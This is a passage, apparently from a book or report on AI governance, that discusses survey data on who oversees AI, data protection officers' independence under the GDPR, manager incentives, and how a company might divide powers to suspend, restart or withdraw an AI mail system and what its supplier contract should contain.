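AI oversight often goes to people who already have another job. *Privacy Governance Report 2024*, an IAPP survey (Jones, Kanthasamy and colleagues, 2024), found that 80 percent of respondents had received extra responsibilities. Of these, 68 percent had taken on AI governance (an organisation's rules and controls for AI). That is about 54 percent of all respondents, although the 68 percent is sometimes reported as a share of all privacy professionals.

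The IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (Sentinella, Fuelle and colleagues, 2025) surveyed more than 670 people in 45 countries in spring 2024. Primary responsibility for AI governance lay with privacy in 22 percent of cases, with legal and compliance in another 22 percent, and with IT in 17 percent. AdExchanger's *Who Actually Owns AI Governance?* puts the figure for privacy at 67 percent, but this seems to be a misreading of the IAPP report. There, 67 percent is the share of respondents with privacy in charge who felt confident about complying with the AI Act.

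The same article claims that 48 percent of companies lack the budget for governance. The number matches one in IAPP's *Navigate* (2025), where 48 percent of more than 600 respondents picked insufficient budget and resources as a top risk, but people can name a risk that their own company has avoided. The 2024 survey asked about respondents' own organisations, and IAPP reports that 64 percent called their AI governance budget insufficient, while 18 percent called it sufficient. In addition, 44 percent named the lack of a clear mandate as a difficulty in reporting on AI governance.

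Privacy teams also seem to be getting smaller. In ISACA's *State of Privacy 2026*, a survey of more than 1,800 privacy professionals, the median privacy team had five people, down from eight a year earlier. It had nine the year before that, according to ISACA's *Exploring the State of Privacy in 2025* (2025). In the latest survey, 43 percent said their privacy budget was underfunded, and half expected it to shrink within 12 months. Part of the drop in staff could be due to more replies from small organisations, since different people may answer each year.

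Many people do not know how quickly their organisation could stop an AI system. ISACA's 2026 AI Pulse Poll asked more than 3,400 people in IT audit, security, privacy and related fields how quickly they could halt one after a security incident. Of these, 32 percent thought they could do it within an hour, and 56 percent did not know. Only 12 percent said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI and tested it regularly. These figures do not show how many organisations are unable to stop a system, because an auditor who doesn't know the answer may have a colleague who does. Even so, whoever notices a fault needs to know whom to call.

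IAPP and ISACA both sell training and certificates in this field and survey people close to it. Ashley Casovan, who runs IAPP's AI Governance Center, told AdExchanger that surveying privacy professionals introduces "a little bias". The surveys are better evidence of what these professionals experience than of what happens in companies that don't employ any.

### The data protection officer's independence

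Under Article 38 of the GDPR, a data protection officer may take on other duties, such as controlling the mail system, only if they do not create a conflict of interest. She otherwise seems a natural choice for that role. The company must involve her early in all data protection matters. It may not instruct her on how to perform her tasks, or dismiss or penalise her for performing them, and she reports directly to the highest level of management.

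In *X-FAB Dresden* in February 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a data protection officer may have a conflict of interest if their other duties involve determining the purposes and means of processing personal data. National courts have to decide this case by case. The company had dismissed the chair of its works council, which represents the employees, from his other role as data protection officer. Germany's Federal Labour Court later ruled that the two positions were incompatible in this case.

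The officer should therefore not approve the mail system, because she would later have to check her own decision. She should not run it either. In the examples so far, she has rerouted scanned letters and decided whether to refuse requests, but in a real company it would be safer for the head of the data protection team to make these decisions with her advice. In a small firm where the officer is the whole team, another manager would have to make them.

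It is less clear whether the officer may stop the system. A suspension changes how the company processes its mail, so it could count as a decision about means. But if management has already decided that clerks will read all the mail whenever a limit is broken, an officer who reports a broken limit is only applying that decision. The cautious solution is to let her demand a suspension and have another manager order it. If top management refuses, it should record its reasons, as EU guidance recommends when an organisation rejects its data protection officer's advice.

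Compliance managers can also have a conflict of interest. In 2020 the Belgian data protection authority fined the telecoms company Proximus 50,000 euros because its data protection officer also headed compliance, risk management and audit.

### Managers judged on delivery or uptime

No comparable rule limits the project manager, but his incentives may be stronger. Suppose he gets a bonus if the mail system launches by 1 June. Another month of testing would cost him the bonus, while a request missed in September would not affect him, because by then he will be on another project. Even if he is honest, the bonus could lead him to leave the most difficult scanned letters out of the test, or to treat an unclear message as "not a request".

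The person who proposes a launch can present the evidence, but somebody else should accept the test results. The company could also tie half of the proposer's bonus to the system's recall six months after launch.

An IT manager's targets usually include uptime, the share of time that a system is available. A manager whose mail system runs all month meets this target even if the system misses 60 requests, but may fall short by stopping it for two days as a precaution. The company can remove this incentive to keep a faulty system running by not counting precautionary stops as downtime.

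The executive with the power to stop a system may also have chosen it. Schellman's *The Enterprise Accountability Gap* (2026) reports that the chief information officer or head of IT decides on AI purchases in 42 percent of organisations. Schellman, which sells AI assessments, bases this figure on a survey of more than 500 US business leaders. In most of these organisations, the executive who decides on a tool also answers for its failures. Schellman warns that such an executive has a reason to consider the risk low, and that no other department is in a position to challenge the decision.

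An IT manager should be able to stop a system alone, despite his conflict of interest, because he can switch it off faster than anyone else. He should need someone else's agreement to restart it. The head of the data protection team also has a conflict, since her clerks have to read all the mail during a suspension. The company is unlikely to find anyone without an interest in the outcome, but it can divide the decisions between people whose interests differ.

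### Individuals or institutions?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green doubts that better-placed individuals would be enough. He examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Some prohibit fully automated decisions, others stress human discretion, and others require "meaningful" human input. Green argues that people largely cannot provide the oversight these policies require. He also thinks the policies do harm, because having a reviewer makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable and shifts responsibility from the agency and its supplier to the staff.

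Green therefore wants agencies to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and that evidence supports the proposed form of human oversight. The public would then have a say through a democratic review before the agency could use the algorithm.

Johann Laux's *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) starts from the same weakness, that overseers may lack competence or have harmful incentives. Laux argues that organisations should therefore plan for overseers to fail, as democracies plan for bad officials. The paper's principles include justifying decisions, limiting the length of mandates, deciding collectively and holding overseers accountable. At the mail company, the power to restart the system could lapse after a year unless management renews it, and each restart could require two signatures.

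Experiments support much of this criticism. Anthropic's paid testers rejected only about one in seven dangerous commands, and trained physicians still did worse when ChatGPT gave them flawed advice. More authority alone could not have prevented either group's errors.

Institutions still depend on individuals to notice problems and act on them. If a woman's former husband may receive her new address this afternoon, a review board that meets every quarter cannot act in time to protect her. Sterz and colleagues expect people with power, knowledge, self-control and the right intentions to reduce risks, and Gaube and colleagues want organisations to design the work so that overseers can do this. On this view, weak results from human oversight are a reason to improve the overseer's position.

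The two positions are compatible in practice. Managers at the Michigan hospital might not have known about the excess sepsis alerts without the nurses, but the nurses could not have switched the alerts off for the whole hospital. The nurses also could not have found the cases the model missed on their own, because that took a large study.

Institutional review can also be ineffective if nobody has to act on it, as when Amsterdam continued with Smart Check after its Participation Council objected. A company that wants outside review should therefore decide beforehand who must respond, by when, and what happens if they disagree. According to IAPP, Mastercard sends potentially high-risk AI projects to a council of senior leaders, co-chaired by its chief privacy officer and its chief AI and data officer. The co-chairs at least represent two different interests.

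Institutional proof and separate duties seem most useful for decisions that can wait, such as approving, restarting or withdrawing a system. One trained person should be able to suspend a system, because waiting for a committee can do more harm than a mistaken suspension.

### A division of powers for the mail company

The mail company could divide its decisions like this:

| Decision | Who may make it | Conditions |
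|---|---|---|
| Raise an alarm | Any employee | The manager on duty replies within an hour |
| Suspend at once | Head of the data protection team or IT manager, each alone | Clerks read the mail; the head of legal sets a review date |
| Demand a suspension | Data protection officer | The manager on duty orders it; only the managing director may refuse, in writing |
| Restart | Head of the data protection team and head of legal together | The system has passed a new test; neither of them repaired it |
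| Withdraw | Managing director | The head of legal proposes it, with the officer's advice attached |

The managing director decides whether to withdraw the system because withdrawal affects several departments' budgets and staff. Under the stopping rules, the director needs a written reason to keep a system that has failed its final test. The head of legal may normally change the 95 percent criterion, but not while the system is suspended. Otherwise, one person could lower the criterion and then declare that the system meets it.

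The person who may suspend the system should act even on a fairly weak suspicion. Suppose the company has lowered the threshold, so the system costs 4,250 euros a week including missed requests, while reading by hand costs 6,750. Suspending a working system for a week therefore wastes 2,500 euros. If an update has broken the system and it misses 15 requests a week, the missed requests cost 30,000 euros and the flagged mail another 2,250. A suspension would then save 25,500 euros. If *p* is the chance that the system is broken, a suspension is worthwhile when

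*p* × 25,500 > (1 − *p*) × 2,500

Suspending the system is worthwhile whenever the chance of such a fault, *p*, is above about 9 percent. A manager who suspends it each time she sees a 10 percent chance will be wrong nine times out of ten, but the company will still save money on average. If her superiors criticise her for every false alarm, she will soon wait until she is almost certain. The GDPR protects data protection officers from penalties for doing their job, but not team leaders who stop a system, so the company should promise them the same protection in writing.

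The company also needs deputies to cover holidays. If the managing director does not respond to the officer's demand within two hours, the manager on duty should suspend the system. Twice a year, the company should practise a suspension without warning, to measure the time from the alarm to the moment clerks receive all the mail and to check that current staff have the password.

Once a year, an outside reviewer could run a separate set of seeded cases and examine several decisions about whether to suspend the system, including at least one where it was left running. The reviewer should report to the managing director and have no part in selling or running the system.

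Managers who oversee a system can leave the technical work to others. In the opinion piece *When AI governance lands on privacy's desk*, Troester-Falk suggests that privacy staff can require a bias test, but data scientists should design and run it. Troester-Falk also recommends putting such arrangements in writing, because verbal ones rarely survive a reorganisation.

### What the supplier's contract must contain

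The company can stop using the system without the provider's consent, but it may need the provider's help to find out what went wrong. The contract should give the company the right to know which model and version is running, who hosts it, and how each version performed in tests, including how many real cases the tests contained. The company also needs access to the logs, even after the contract ends. Article 28 of the GDPR already requires a provider that processes personal data for a company to allow audits and supply the information needed to show compliance with that article. It does not entitle the company to know how many requests the system misses on scanned letters.

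The company could ask for 30 days' notice of updates, a chance to test the new version on its own mail, and the right to keep the old one for another 60 days. Urgent security fixes need an exception, with notice on the same day. The contract should define an update broadly enough to include changes to the model's instructions and the threshold, since a single added instruction contributed to the decline in Claude Code's quality. The provider also has to get the same promises from the hosting company, because it cannot announce a change it does not know about.

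A right to exit matters most when the system performs badly but the company is committed for years. Suppose the licence costs 12,000 euros a month. With the lower threshold, the system would cost 29,000 euros a month in total, compared with 27,000 for hand reading, so withdrawing it would save money. If the company had to keep paying the licence fee after withdrawal, hand reading would bring the total to 39,000 euros, and the company would probably keep the system. The contract should therefore let the company suspend the system without a penalty and cancel if it fails two agreed tests. The provider should then return the company's data and settings in a usable format, delete its own copies, and help with the handover for a few months.

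Managers should also check what the contract requires their own staff to do. *Unsafe at any AUC* warns that suppliers can use human review to shift liability to their customers. If the contract states that the customer must check every output, the company has agreed to read all of the about 9,000 unflagged messages each month. When the system misses a request, the supplier can blame a clerk who never saw the message. The company should have this clause changed to describe the checks it actually carries out.

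A small company may not get all of these rights from a large supplier. It can still choose a short-term contract and keep control of the connection between its mail server and the AI system. The IT manager can then send all mail to the clerks by changing one setting, even if the supplier does not respond.
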